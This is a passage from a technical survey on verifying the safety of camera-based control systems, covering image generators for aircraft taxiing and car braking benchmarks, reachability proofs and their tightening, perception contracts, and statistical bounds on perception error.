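|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Convolutional GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
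| Braking, colour | Self-attention GAN | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The colour GAN has 130 times as many parameters as the colour world model, but the world model's RMSE is 38% lower. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. The colour world model received the sun's altitude for each test image, while every GAN had its latents fixed at the centre of their range. The GAN therefore had to match images taken at dawn and at noon with the same picture. In the grey comparison, where neither generator received the altitude, the world model's RMSE was only 10% lower.

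Scoring a single image also favours generators that produce an average. Suppose a generator reproduced the real variation perfectly. A random image from it would usually show different conditions from the test image, and its RMSE would be √2, or 1.41, times that of a generator that always produced the average image. The GAN's RMSE was at most 1.29 times the world model's on taxiing and 1.12 times on grey braking, so these differences alone do not show that the GANs were worse at representing variation. In colour the ratio was 1.62. (An image at the centre of the latent range is not quite a random draw, so the comparison with 1.41 is rough.)

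The SSIM scores are stronger evidence against the braking GANs, whose images lost much of the scene's structure. The world models had an advantage on this metric too, because their training loss included it. They were also trained on the same collection of drives that the test images came from, whereas the GANs' training images are unpublished. On taxiing, the bias favored the distilled GAN, which was trained to copy a network whose training data included the test images, but it still scored worse.

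### Do latents help or harm?

Geng and colleagues argue that latents without physical meaning harm verification. Nobody knows which range of z corresponds to real conditions, so a cautious verification has to use a wide range and cover images that the camera would never take. In their pendulum example, with angle and speed nearly fixed, varying two GAN latents between −0.1 and 0.1 let the pendulum appear where there should have been background. Pixels whose true brightness was zero had upper bounds of 5 to 10. They consider this a structural problem that more training cannot solve.

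The results support only the narrower conclusion that this GAN was a poor substitute for the camera on these tasks. CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum are simple computer drawings, and the state fixes nearly everything in them that matters. The latents have no real variation to represent, so any effect they have is an error. Geng and colleagues also changed the training method when they removed the latents, replacing the discriminator with direct comparison to real images, so their results cannot show how much each change contributed to the improvement. A test of the latents alone would train the same network in the same way with and without them. The FiLM design also shows that a generator can have latents that cannot move the pendulum.

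The range allowed for the latents matters as much as whether they are included. In its closed-loop tests, the earlier version of the study let the GAN's latents vary between −0.8 and 0.8, the range from the taxiing benchmark, and the verifier failed to certify any starting cell on MountainCar or braking. Cai and colleagues trained their own braking GAN with four latents drawn from a standard normal distribution but verified it with each latent between −0.01 and 0.01. All four latents of a random draw fall within those limits about four times in a billion. Within them, the generator probably produces little more than one image per distance, so the proof covers almost no variation from the latents. This supports both Geng and colleagues' complaint that a useful range is hard to choose for verification and Akinwande and colleagues' objection that a box of GAN latents corresponds to no clear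 set of conditions.

Akinwande and colleagues object that a deterministic generator, with one image per state, omits the environmental variation that makes the problem hard. The objection is right for braking, because a car 20 m from an obstacle gets different images at dawn and at noon, and a proof about a single compromise image covers neither. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may struggle with large changes in lighting or cluttered backgrounds. Their earlier version treated such variation as part of the generator's error and enlarged the final set of states by the 95% bound. That can account for the variation statistically if each condition is as common as it was in the recorded runs, but it gives no guarantee for a particular condition such as a low sun.

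The fidelity scores offer only indirect support for physical latents. From the grey to the colour version of braking, the GANs' RMSE barely changed (0.186 to 0.191), while the world model's fell from 0.167 to 0.118. Only the colour world model received the sun's altitude, which suggests that this latent explains a good part of the drop, although the networks and images also differ in other ways. The taxiing and grey braking models had no physical latent, so their better scores are not evidence that latents have physical meaning. Nobody has published the recall metric for these world models, which would measure how close each real image comes to the set that the verifier considers. For colour braking, the RMSE of 0.118 sets an upper limit on the average distance, because choosing the best altitude for each image could only reduce the error.

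Physical latents don't remove the inflation that concerns Geng and colleagues, because the verified model lets the sun's altitude change freely from one step to the next, whereas it stayed fixed during each training drive. Even so, Akinwande and colleagues could decide more than 80% of the colour benchmark's cells with the full range of 0 to 90 degrees, and nearly all of the remaining cells were still unanalysed. Unlike GAN latents, physical latents can also be restricted to a meaningful range. If a proof fails for all altitudes, the verifier can repeat it for those above 20 degrees, and a successful proof then gives a condition for when the car may drive.

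## Closed-loop proofs with an image generator, and how they are tightened

Most closed-loop proofs with an image generator concern the taxiing aircraft and the braking car. In both cases the main difficulty has been that the computed sets of states are much larger than the true ones.

### The taxiing proof

Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each 17 cm wide and about half a degree high. For each cell, they computed the smallest and largest steering angles the controller could command, over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables. Their verifier bounds the angle, then repeatedly splits the input ranges and bounds the angle on each part until the bounds are within 0.0001 of the true extremes.

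The equations of motion turn these limits into limits on the next state. Sine and tangent both increase over the angles involved, so the largest heading and steering angle give the upper limits and the smallest give the lower limits. Every cell that overlaps the resulting rectangle counts as a possible successor.

To find the safe cells, Katz and colleagues set F(c) = 1 for every cell c that lies more than 10 m from the centreline. For all other cells,

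F(c) = the largest F(c′) among the successors c′ of c.

Dynamic programming solves this equation by setting F to zero in the other cells and updating it until it stops changing. A cell with F = 0 has no path off the runway, however long the aircraft taxis. A cell with F = 1 is inconclusive, because its path may exist only in the overapproximation. In the inconclusive cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has too little time to turn.

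A forward computation shows that the aircraft also converges. From any position on the runway and any heading within 10 degrees of the centreline, the reachable set shrinks to a small region around the centreline and stops changing after 16 seconds. This region is invariant, so the aircraft stays in it.

### Composition and unrolling

The sets in this proof are too large partly because of one-step error. The rectangle combines the largest heading with the largest steering angle, even though the controller steers back when the heading is large. Rounding to whole cells then adds multi-step error.

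Cai and colleagues reduce the error within a step by composition, which treats the generator, controller and motion as one function. For each cell, the verifier does the following:

1. It passes the cell and the latents through both networks as star sets. Within each resulting piece, the steering angle is an exact linear function of the position, heading and latents.
2. It replaces the sine and tangent with straight lines, plus an interval that is certain to contain the error.
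3. It adds up the terms of the motion, so that a steering correction offsets the heading error that caused it.
4. It marks the grid cells that the resulting pieces touch.

Unrolling reduces the error between steps. The verifier passes the pieces from the first step directly through a second copy of the loop, and starts again from whole cells only after the second step. It still records which cells the aircraft can occupy after the first step, because the aircraft could leave the runway at that point.

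| Method | Cells reached from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final set | Time to converge | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' method | 55 | 661 | 22 s | not reported |
| Composition, one step | 40 | 383 | 22 s | 51 hours |
| Composition, two steps | 25 | 240 | 26 s | 3,955 hours |

The older method's final set is 175% larger than the two-step method's. However, the older method had already proved the taxiing properties, and the second step made the computation take 77 times as long. The extra precision mattered in harder variants. With cells twice as wide and high, and starts up to 9 m from the centreline, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less-trained controller, the older method failed and both versions of composition succeeded.

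Cai and colleagues first tried a simpler form of composition, adding the motion to the network as a last layer and bounding the result with the verifier α,β-CROWN. This failed on taxiing because the initial bounds on the steering angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent becomes infinite.

### Why slower control made the braking proof easier

The simpler form works for the braking car, whose motion is linear. Star sets don't work here, because the networks are too large and not all of their activation functions are ReLUs. Cai and colleagues divided the states into 100 × 100 cells and unrolled up to three steps. They worked backwards, marking every cell that might lead to a collision and every cell that might lead to a marked one.

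Simulations found collisions from 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. Most of these collisions are unavoidable, since about 32% of all starting states leave too little room even for constant full braking. Of the other cells, one-step analysis proved none safe, two-step analysis proved 384 safe, and three-step analysis proved 2,669 safe, leaving 3,868 unresolved.

One-step analysis failed even for a car almost 60 m from the obstacle and slower than 0.3 m/s, because the cells are too large. Each spans 0.6 m in distance and 0.3 m/s in speed. With the brake released, the car loses only 0.13 m/s in a 0.05-second step, and it would have to decelerate at 6 m/s² to cross a cell's whole speed range in that time. A car that starts at the top of the range is therefore still within it after the step, but slightly closer to the obstacle. The verifier marks the next cell as reachable and starts again from all of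 that cell's states, including those at the original speed. When this repeats, the car in the analysis reaches the obstacle without ever slowing down.

Rounding to whole cells also changes the distance by up to 0.6 m each time. A car braking fully from 10 m/s stops in about 1.3 seconds. In that time, rounding every 0.05 seconds could put the car about 15 m too close to the obstacle, compared with about 3 m if the verifier rounds every 0.3 seconds.

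Cai and colleagues therefore tried slower controllers, which issue commands 10 or 5 times a second instead of 20. The table arranges their results by the time between roundings, which is the control period multiplied by the number of unrolled steps.

| Time between roundings | Cells proved safe at 20 Hz | At 10 Hz | At 5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0 | | |
| 0.10 s | 384 | 390 | |
| 0.15 s | 2,669 | | |
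| 0.20 s | | 2,892 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | | 5,739 | |
| 0.40 s | | | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | | | 6,035 |

The number of proved cells depends almost entirely on this time. At 20 Hz, three steps cover only 0.15 seconds, and a fourth copy of the networks would have made the computation impractical. At 10 Hz, the same three copies cover 0.3 seconds, and the unresolved share falls from 38.7% to 7.4%. It falls further to 3.5% at 5 Hz.

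With slower control, the number of cells with simulated collisions rose by 1.7% at 10 Hz and by 4.4% at 5 Hz. A proof at 10 Hz also does not apply to the same controller at 20 Hz, because the car can take a different path at each rate.

The colour version, whose networks include self-attention layers, gave nearly the same results at 10 Hz: 390, 2,890 and 5,707 cells for one, two and three steps, with 7.8% unresolved. This also suggests that the grid limited the proofs more than the networks did. The networks determined the computing time, which was 3,609 hours for three steps in colour and 374 hours in grey.

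### Control that never pauses

The taxiing benchmark shows the same effect. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) verified 90% of the cells when the controller ran at 1 Hz, 89% at 2 Hz, 76% at 10 Hz and none at 100 Hz. At 100 Hz, an aircraft heading 10 degrees off course moves less than 1 cm sideways per step, while a cell is 17 cm wide.

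They then considered the limiting case, in which the controller adjusts the steering continuously. No fixed number of network copies can represent this, so they replaced the generator and controller with a simple formula in each cell:

steering angle = a·p + b·θ + c, plus or minus an error e.

Linear regression on the networks' outputs gives a, b and c, and the largest observed deviation gives e. CORA can then follow the differential equations over a whole time step before rounding to cells.

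CORA also computes the aircraft's states during each step, whereas a step-by-step model contains only those at the end. The intermediate states matter because the formula holds only in a limited region around the cell. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues estimate this region from simulations and enlarge it. If the computed path leaves the region, they enlarge it further and repeat the calculation.

The method verified 84% of the cells, more than at 10 Hz, but this is not yet a proof because the error e comes from samples. A network verifier still has to confirm that the networks never deviate from the formula by more than e. For about 80% of the cells, the verifiers ran out of time or stopped with an error, even though α,β-CROWN had up to 12 hours per cell. In the rest, they confirmed most of the formulas but found a few deviations about 5% larger than allowed. Enlarging e by 10% reduced the verified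 share only to 83%, but most checks remained undecided. The network-verification community has since adopted these checks as a competition benchmark, still used in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### Choosing which variable to split

A verifier can start with one large cell instead of a uniform grid and split only the cells it cannot decide. With four state variables, halving a cell along every variable produces 16 cells, so it is better to choose one variable to split along.

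Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, distinguish two reasons why a cell stays undecided. A mixed cell contains both safe and unsafe starting states, so even exact bounds on the whole cell can't settle it. It has to be split along the boundary between the safe and unsafe states. A loose cell is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, but the verifier's bounds are too wide to show it.

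To tell them apart, Geng and colleagues simulate 1,000 runs and record the margin by which each satisfies or violates the property. They then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to these margins to predict the margin for other starting states. If the predicted margin changes sign within a cell, they treat the cell as mixed and split it along the variable with which the prediction varies most. They treat every other undecided cell as loose. A wrong prediction can waste time but cannot produce a false proof, because every verdict still comes from sound bounds.

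When a cell's bounds are too loose, a common rule is to cut the variable with the widest range relative to the initial set. This works well when the controller receives the state directly, but in an image-based loop, the width of a variable's range is a poor guide to how much it loosens the bounds. Across the four test systems, the generator and controller caused 67 to 78% of the excess width on average, and the motion caused the rest. In these two networks, a wide set of images leads to a wide set of commands, so the most useful cut is the one that most narrows the range of images over the whole run.

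Action-guided splitting estimates this effect by simulation. For each variable, it cuts the cell in half and simulates one run from the centre of each half. It then adds up the differences between the commands in the two runs:

score = Σₜ |uₜ − uₜ′|,

where u and u′ are the commands at step t. The verifier cuts the variable with the highest score.

Geng and colleagues compared this rule with others on two four-variable systems, allowing 800 seconds on an ordinary processor. The table gives the share of starting states that remained undecided.

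| Variable cut in a loose cell | CartPole | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 21.88% | 80.55% |
| The widest | 17.94% | 76.39% |
| The one that most changes the predicted margin | 63.36% | 60.96% |
| The one that most changes the current command | 86.11% | 83.25% |
| The one that most changes the commands over the run | 8.18% | 55.55% |

The cart's velocity in CartPole explains much of the difference. Velocity hardly affects whether the pole stays within its limit, so the margin rule made only 6% of its cuts on it. The rule based on the current command never cut velocity, because a single image doesn't show it. But velocity affects where the cart appears in later images, and therefore the later commands, and action-guided splitting made 34% of its cuts on it.

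The braking problem differs from the benchmark above. The car starts 6 to 8 m from the obstacle, and the two additional variables are brake strength and the deceleration with the brakes released. Neither is visible in an image, and together they received 53% of the cuts. More than half of the starting states were still undecided. The CartPole result covers only 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, and neither system's generator has latents. With only two variables, the choice of splitting rule mattered less, and action-guided splitting roughly matched the best alternative.

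Splitting more cells was also a better use of time than bounding each one more precisely. CROWN gave narrower bounds than the faster variant Geng and colleagues used, but took 53 to 70 times as long per cell.

### Resolving the braking benchmark

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues resolved every cell of the grey braking benchmark at the original 20 Hz. They used the 10,000 cells only as starting sets and never rounded to the grid afterwards, which removed the error that had blocked the earlier proof. Each analysis follows the car for up to 238 steps (11.9 seconds), long enough for a car at the top speed of 30 m/s to stop with the brakes released, so the proof needs no further time limit.

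The procedure applies cheap methods first and passes on only what they leave undecided:

- Falsification simulates at least 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latents per cell. If one leads to a collision, the whole cell counts as unsafe.
- Forward analysis computes a box of possible states after every step. It proves the cell safe if the upper limit on speed reaches zero while the lower limit on distance is still positive.
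- Refinement adjusts the linear bounds and divides the cell into as many as 36 parts (144 for three difficult cells).
- Symbolic analysis bounds several unrolled steps at once, as Cai and colleagues did.
- Backward analysis computes which states could lead to a collision. If the forward set at an intermediate step contains none of them, the cell is safe.

Backward analysis used to be rare, which *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) attributes to the difficulty of running a network in reverse. Akinwande and colleagues had already combined forward and backward analysis in FaBRIC, for controllers that receive the exact state. For controllers that receive images, the combination decided more cells than any other analysis.

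| Result | Grey, original GAN | Colour, world model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, by falsification | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Safe, by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Safe, by refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Safe, by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Safe, by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

Almost all of the time on the grey benchmark, about 1,030 hours, went to cells that Cai and colleagues had left unresolved. The 2,669 cells they had proved safe took less than 10 hours. (The 374 hours that Akinwande and colleagues quote for the earlier method are for its 10 Hz version, on unspecified hardware.)

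Symbolic analysis decided only three cells, although unrolling had been essential to the earlier proof. Akinwande and colleagues have not determined why. One likely reason is that unrolling helped mainly by making the verifier round to the grid less often, and the new procedure does not round to the grid at all.

In the colour version, the procedure decided 82% of the cells. It had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells, which are probably the slowest to analyse. On the grey benchmark, the first 80% of the cells took 160 hours and the remaining 20% took 880. If the colour version follows the same pattern, a complete result would take about 3,600 hours.

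The grey result is complete, but it covers almost no variation in the images because the GAN's latents have a narrow range. The colour result, by contrast, covers every altitude of the sun. The bounds for both results use 32-bit arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues do not guarantee that rounding errors inside the bounding software are harmless.

### The cost of attention layers

The colour result is for an easier system than the original colour benchmark. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with their much smaller world model because the verification problem with the GAN did not fit in their GPU's memory. They also replaced the attention-based perception network with a convolutional one.

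Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the image. A convolution multiplies pixel values by fixed weights, so its output is linear in the image. An attention layer also computes its weights from the image, using the softmax function to turn them into positive shares that add up to one. The verifier has to enclose the products and the softmax between linear bounds, and the gaps between these bounds grow with the range of images. Exact solvers can have trouble with these operations too. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the verifier Marabou missed counterexamples in image networks with attention, a problem its developers traced to the optimisation solver it used.

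To measure how much computation the proofs take, Akinwande and colleagues gave each of three perception networks about 10 GPU-hours, with the same world model and the same initial block of 100 cells.

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average error in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

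The convolutional network finished the block and continued with other cells. Between networks of similar size and accuracy, using attention more than halved the number of proofs. The original attention network estimates distance more than twice as accurately as the other two, but each of its proofs took about an hour, compared with five minutes for the convolutional network.

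## Proofs that rest on a bound on perception error

Practical perception systems often use much larger images than the 32 by 32 pixels of the braking benchmark. The lane detector LaneNet takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, or about 393,000 brightness values, and contains two 18-layer networks. For a modular controller, a proof can leave out the camera and the network by assuming a bound on the error in estimates such as the car's distance from the centre of the lane. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) lists this as one of three approaches, alongside verifying the network with a sensor model and replacing perception with a probabilistic model.

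### Conformance and correctness

Researchers call such a limit a perception contract. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M that assigns a set of permitted estimates, M(x), to each true state x. For a stated range of states and conditions, it has to meet two requirements:

- Conformance: in every state x and under every condition in the range, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
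- Correctness: the closed loop is safe even if the controller receives the worst estimate in M(x) at every step.

If conformance and correctness both hold, and the machine stays within the stated range of states, the real loop is safe. Loosening the contract makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove. For example, a contract that permits every possible estimate always has conformance, but it usually makes correctness impossible to prove.

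Suppose a machine follows x′ = x − 0.5x̂, where x̂ is the estimate of x, and the contract is

|x̂ − x| ≤ 0.1 + 0.05|x|.

Writing the estimate as x + e, where e is the error, gives x′ = 0.5x − 0.5e. The largest permitted error then gives

|x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5(0.1 + 0.05|x|) = 0.525|x| + 0.05.

If |x| ≤ 0.106, the next state satisfies |x′| ≤ 0.525 × 0.106 + 0.05 = 0.1057, which is below 0.106. The interval from −0.106 to 0.106 is therefore an invariant set. A machine that starts in this interval stays there as long as conformance holds throughout it, so conformance need not hold outside it.

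The calculation also shows how fast the error can grow with |x| before the controller fails to correct it. With an error limit of 0.1 + s|x|, the bound becomes |x′| ≤ (0.5 + 0.5s)|x| + 0.05, which guarantees that large states shrink only if s is below 1. At s = 1, the contract allows an estimate of zero in every state, in which case the controller never acts.

### Errors that grow with distance from the training data

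A network tends to be accurate near the states in its training data and less accurate elsewhere. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, turned this into a guarantee for machines with known linear motion. They assume that the perception error is at most R₀ at the training states and grows by at most S per unit of distance from them, up to a distance r:

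error ≤ R₀ + S × distance.

The distance depends in turn on the error, because a controller acting on wrong estimates drives the machine off its route. Let D be the largest distance from the training states with perfect perception, and let Γ be the largest deviation that errors of size 1 can cause. Then

distance ≤ D + Γ × error.

Substituting the error limit into this gives

distance ≤ (D + ΓR₀) / (1 − SΓ),

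provided that SΓ is below 1. If the result is no larger than r, the machine stays where the error limit applies, and the argument is complete. The corresponding error limit is (R₀ + SD)/(1 − SΓ). (The published formula has D in place of SD, which makes the limit too small if S exceeds 1.) In the example above, R₀ = 0.1, S = 0.05 and D = 0. A constant error of 1 shifts the state by 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, so Γ = 1. The distance limit is 0.1/0.95 = 0.105, which matches the direct calculation.

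Dean and colleagues add the condition to the controller design, so the controller must balance accurate route-following against sensitivity to perception errors. Such conditions are often stricter than necessary, but for one class of systems Dean and colleagues construct an error function with slope S that makes the loop unstable if the condition fails. The example is such a case, because the error e = −x has slope 1 and cancels the control.

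The experiments used a simulated vehicle with four state variables and dashboard images of 800 by 600 pixels from the CARLA simulator. One perception system was a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 points, and another matched each image to a database of about 200 reference images. The robust controllers kept the vehicle near the training data, while standard controllers drove it away until perception failed.

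The proof needs the true value of S, which nobody knows for a real camera. Dean and colleagues sample states densely around each training state and take the steepest slope they observe. To get an upper bound, they add a margin based on an assumed limit on how fast the error can change between samples. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In the basic theory, each state produces only one image, so the theory doesn't cover changes in weather, but they expect many of the results to extend to image noise that has a bounded effect on the estimate.

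### Deriving the permitted error from safety

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, choose the size of M from the safety requirement instead of from the observed errors. They divide the states into cells and proceed as follows in each one:

1. Linear regression on labelled images predicts the network's average estimate from the true values. This becomes the centre of M(x), so the contract includes any systematic bias.
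2. An optimisation solver finds the estimate closest to this centre that would make the controller violate an invariant in the next step.
3. The radius of M(x) is set just below the distance to that estimate.

Correctness therefore holds by construction. The program verifier CBMC also checks the contract together with the controller's C code, which can differ slightly from the mathematical formula. Finally, to assess conformance, Hsieh and colleagues run the perception system on test images and measure its "precision", the share of estimates that lie in M(x).

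The main example is an electric car that uses LaneNet to follow a 4 m wide lane at 2.8 m/s. The car's state is its two coordinates and heading. The simulated images show roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn, with the car up to 1.2 m from the centre and up to 15 degrees off course. Computing a contract took between 5 and 23 minutes, depending mainly on the number of cells. With the finest grid, which had 160 cells, precision exceeded 90% in several cells. Precision was higher when the test images showed only two-lane roads, because the estimates then varied less.

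Precision was close to zero where the car was centred and aligned with the lane. This was because the invariant required that the tracking error, which combines distance and heading, never increase, and when the error is near zero, almost any misperception increases it. Hsieh and colleagues then tried an invariant that only keeps the tracking error below 1.27. Precision was no longer low at the centre, but it remained low in the dangerous states, where the car was near an edge and pointing outwards. A robot that follows crop rows with a different network showed a similar pattern across five kinds of field.

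The controller acts ten times a second, so at a precision of 90%, an average of one estimate per second would fall outside the set that the proof covers. Many of these estimates are probably harmless, because the radius reflects the worst state in the cell and the worst direction of error. The measured precision is also uncertain. Each cell has at least 300 test images, which gives 90% confidence that its true precision is no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured value. That confidence applies to each cell separately, so the true precision could be even lower in an average of up to 16 of the 160 cells.

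A ball around an average describes acceptable errors only crudely. A car at the left edge of its lane can stay safe if an estimation error makes it steer too far right, but not if the error makes it steer left. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) therefore expresses the contract as a decision tree that compares sums and differences of true and estimated values with constants. A learning algorithm proposes a tree that accepts all the safe pairs of true and estimated values in the data. A solver then looks for an accepted pair that would break the invariant, and the learner uses any such pair as a counterexample in the next round.

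Even the contract's correctness isn't always fully proved. The solver sometimes returns only false counterexamples, which are pairs that the tree already excludes. Astorga and colleagues then accept the contract, but acknowledge that this is technically not a proof. For some images in the data, LaneNet's estimate would also steer the car off the road. In those regions, Astorga and colleagues require the contract to include only the safe images, so LaneNet is already known to violate the contract.

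### Searching for safe light and weather

A contract that covers every lighting condition may be too loose to prove anything. DaRePC, an algorithm by Li, Yang and colleagues, therefore adjusts the contract and the conditions it covers together. It first fits the contract M to sampled estimates, using regression for the centre and a chosen quantile of the errors for the radius. It then computes the reachable set of the loop with M in place of the perception system. If the reachable set lies entirely outside the required region at some time, the algorithm reports a counterexample. If only part of the set lies outside, it splits the starting states, removes the conditions with the largest perception errors, and fits a new contract.

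In one case study, an aircraft descends from a height of 120 m towards a runway about 2.3 km away. A network finds key points of the runway in the image, and a geometric algorithm calculates the aircraft's pose from them. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. In the other, a drone flies through a sequence of gates, and a particle filter estimates its position and yaw by comparing many candidate positions with the camera images.

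| | Landing | Drone gates |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Fog, ambient light |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Sampled estimates inside the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Estimates inside the contract in new runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs under accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs under rejected conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

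For the drone, the accepted conditions form a region around clear air and bright light. For the landing aircraft, the algorithm rejected many conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, where 1.0 is normal. It also rejected nearly normal light (0.95 to 1.1) when the sun was at an angle of about 14 to 23 degrees to the runway, because glare hid the key points. At the same sun angle, perception was reliable in ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the dim surroundings. A test that varied one factor at a time could miss both effects of the sun.

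Rejection means only that the proof failed, but the simulations suggest that most rejected conditions are dangerous. The result also depends on the starting states. The accepted landings began at heights between 118 and 122 m. For a larger set, from 100 to 140 m, the algorithm found a combination of starting states and light in which all 30 simulated landings failed.

The drone's filter also uses earlier images, so its error in a given state depends on how the drone got there. Li and colleagues therefore sampled states along the planned route, and the contract may not hold if the drone approaches the gates another way.

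A later version proves convergence as well as safety. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) requires a Lyapunov function, a generalized measure of distance from the target, to decrease for every estimate the contract permits. Li and colleagues show that the invariant-based contracts are special cases of this approach, and they apply it to automated landing with both rendered and Google Earth images.

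### Working back from the requirement

The permitted estimates can also be worked out without any data from the network. Suppose the machine in the earlier example only has to stay between −1 and 1. The next state, x − 0.5x̂, is in that range exactly when

2x − 2 ≤ x̂ ≤ 2x + 2.

At x = 0, any estimate from −2 to 2 is acceptable. At x = 1, the acceptable range is 0 to 4, so the estimate may be 3 too high but only 1 too low. Keeping the estimate within the range for each x is the weakest assumption on perception that guarantees safety, because any estimate outside the range would take the machine out of bounds.

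In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derive such assumptions automatically for finite-state systems, using the safety property and models of the controller and the machine. The resulting assumption describes every sequence of network outputs that keeps the system safe. Because it covers sequences, it can in principle permit a wrong output if later outputs correct for it, whereas the contracts above constrain each estimate separately.

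The assumption doesn't depend on a particular network, so it remains valid after retraining. To apply the assumption to an actual network, Păsăreanu and colleagues measure how often the network makes each kind of error and calculate the probability that it violates the assumption. They also propose using the assumption as a monitor during operation.

For continuous systems, Astorga and colleagues warn that the weakest assumption may be too complicated to write in a simple logic. Their contracts are stricter than necessary, but a solver can check them.

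### Conformance rests on tests

In all of these studies, the evidence that a real perception system meets its contract comes from samples. The safety proof for landing assumes that every estimate satisfies the contract, but 1.4% of the estimates in the new runs did not. Each run contained about 1,000 estimates, so there were about 14 violations per landing on average. One of the 30 landings left the computed reachable set, which could not have happened if the contract had held.

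All 30 aircraft still stayed within the required region, probably because the proof allows for the worst permitted error at every step, which leaves room for an occasional larger one. The proof does not establish this explanation, however. With 95% confidence, the 30 successes alone rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

Contract violations can also cause accidents. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) studied 45 cruise-control scenarios in which perception errors had led to safety violations. They corrected the state estimates during driving with an inverted contract, which gives the true states that could have produced an estimate. The correction prevented 33 of the safety violations, and Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 to incomplete conformance. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) use a similar idea to land a real quadcopter in *Learning-based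 Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*.

Astorga and colleagues reply that conformance cannot be proved, because there is no formal description of which images belong to which true state. They propose proving what can be proved and testing the rest. The contract makes those tests more useful because it sets the largest error allowed in each state. Checking estimates against the contract can also reveal an error that was harmless at the car's current speed but would be dangerous at another.

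The reply is convincing for a camera in the open world, but conformance can be proved relative to an image model. A verifier could check that the estimate stays inside M(x) for every image that a generator produces from state x. This would need one pass through the perception network per cell and no unrolling, so it should take much less computation than a closed-loop proof with the same network. The guarantee would depend on how well the generator represents the camera. For simple black-and-white targets, Ladner and colleagues' method already computes a set that contains the true pose if the image noise stays within its assumed limits.

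Test results also apply only to conditions like those in the test. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if states and conditions in operation follow the same distribution as those sampled. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a probabilistic guarantee that adjusts to a change in conditions, and evaluate it on two small benchmarks.

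Some descriptions of these results do not distinguish what was proved from what was tested. The 2021 preprint of Hsieh and colleagues' *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* calls its contracts "abstractions" that guarantee the safety of the closed loop. The published version calls them "approximate abstractions" and guarantees safety only for the approximated loop. In Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Sayan Mitra, a co-author of most of the contract studies, says the work proves that the uncertainty of a network's output lies within certain bounds. The studies prove instead that the controller is safe if the output lies within those bounds. For the landing system, the proof therefore covers the controller and the aircraft's modelled motion, for every estimate the contract permits. The perception system was tested, and 92.4%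 of its sampled estimates met the contract.

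## Statistical bounds on perception error

A closed-loop proof requires a limit on a perception system's future errors, but tests only measure past ones. Statistical methods can provide this limit if a small, stated probability of failure is acceptable. One approach uses the test errors to derive a bound that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and computes reachable sets under that bound. The other calculates the probability of an accident from the measured error rates.

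### A bound on the next error

Split conformal prediction starts with a trained network and N calibration cases that played no part in its training. The errors on these cases, sorted from smallest to largest, are e₁ ≤ e₂ ≤ … ≤ e_N. If the bound may fail with probability α, it is the error at position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 199 and α = 0.05, k = 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the 190th smallest error is the bound. A new error makes 200 errors in all and is equally likely to take any place in their ranking. It exceeds the bound only if it is among the ten largest, which has a probability of at most 10/200, or 5%.

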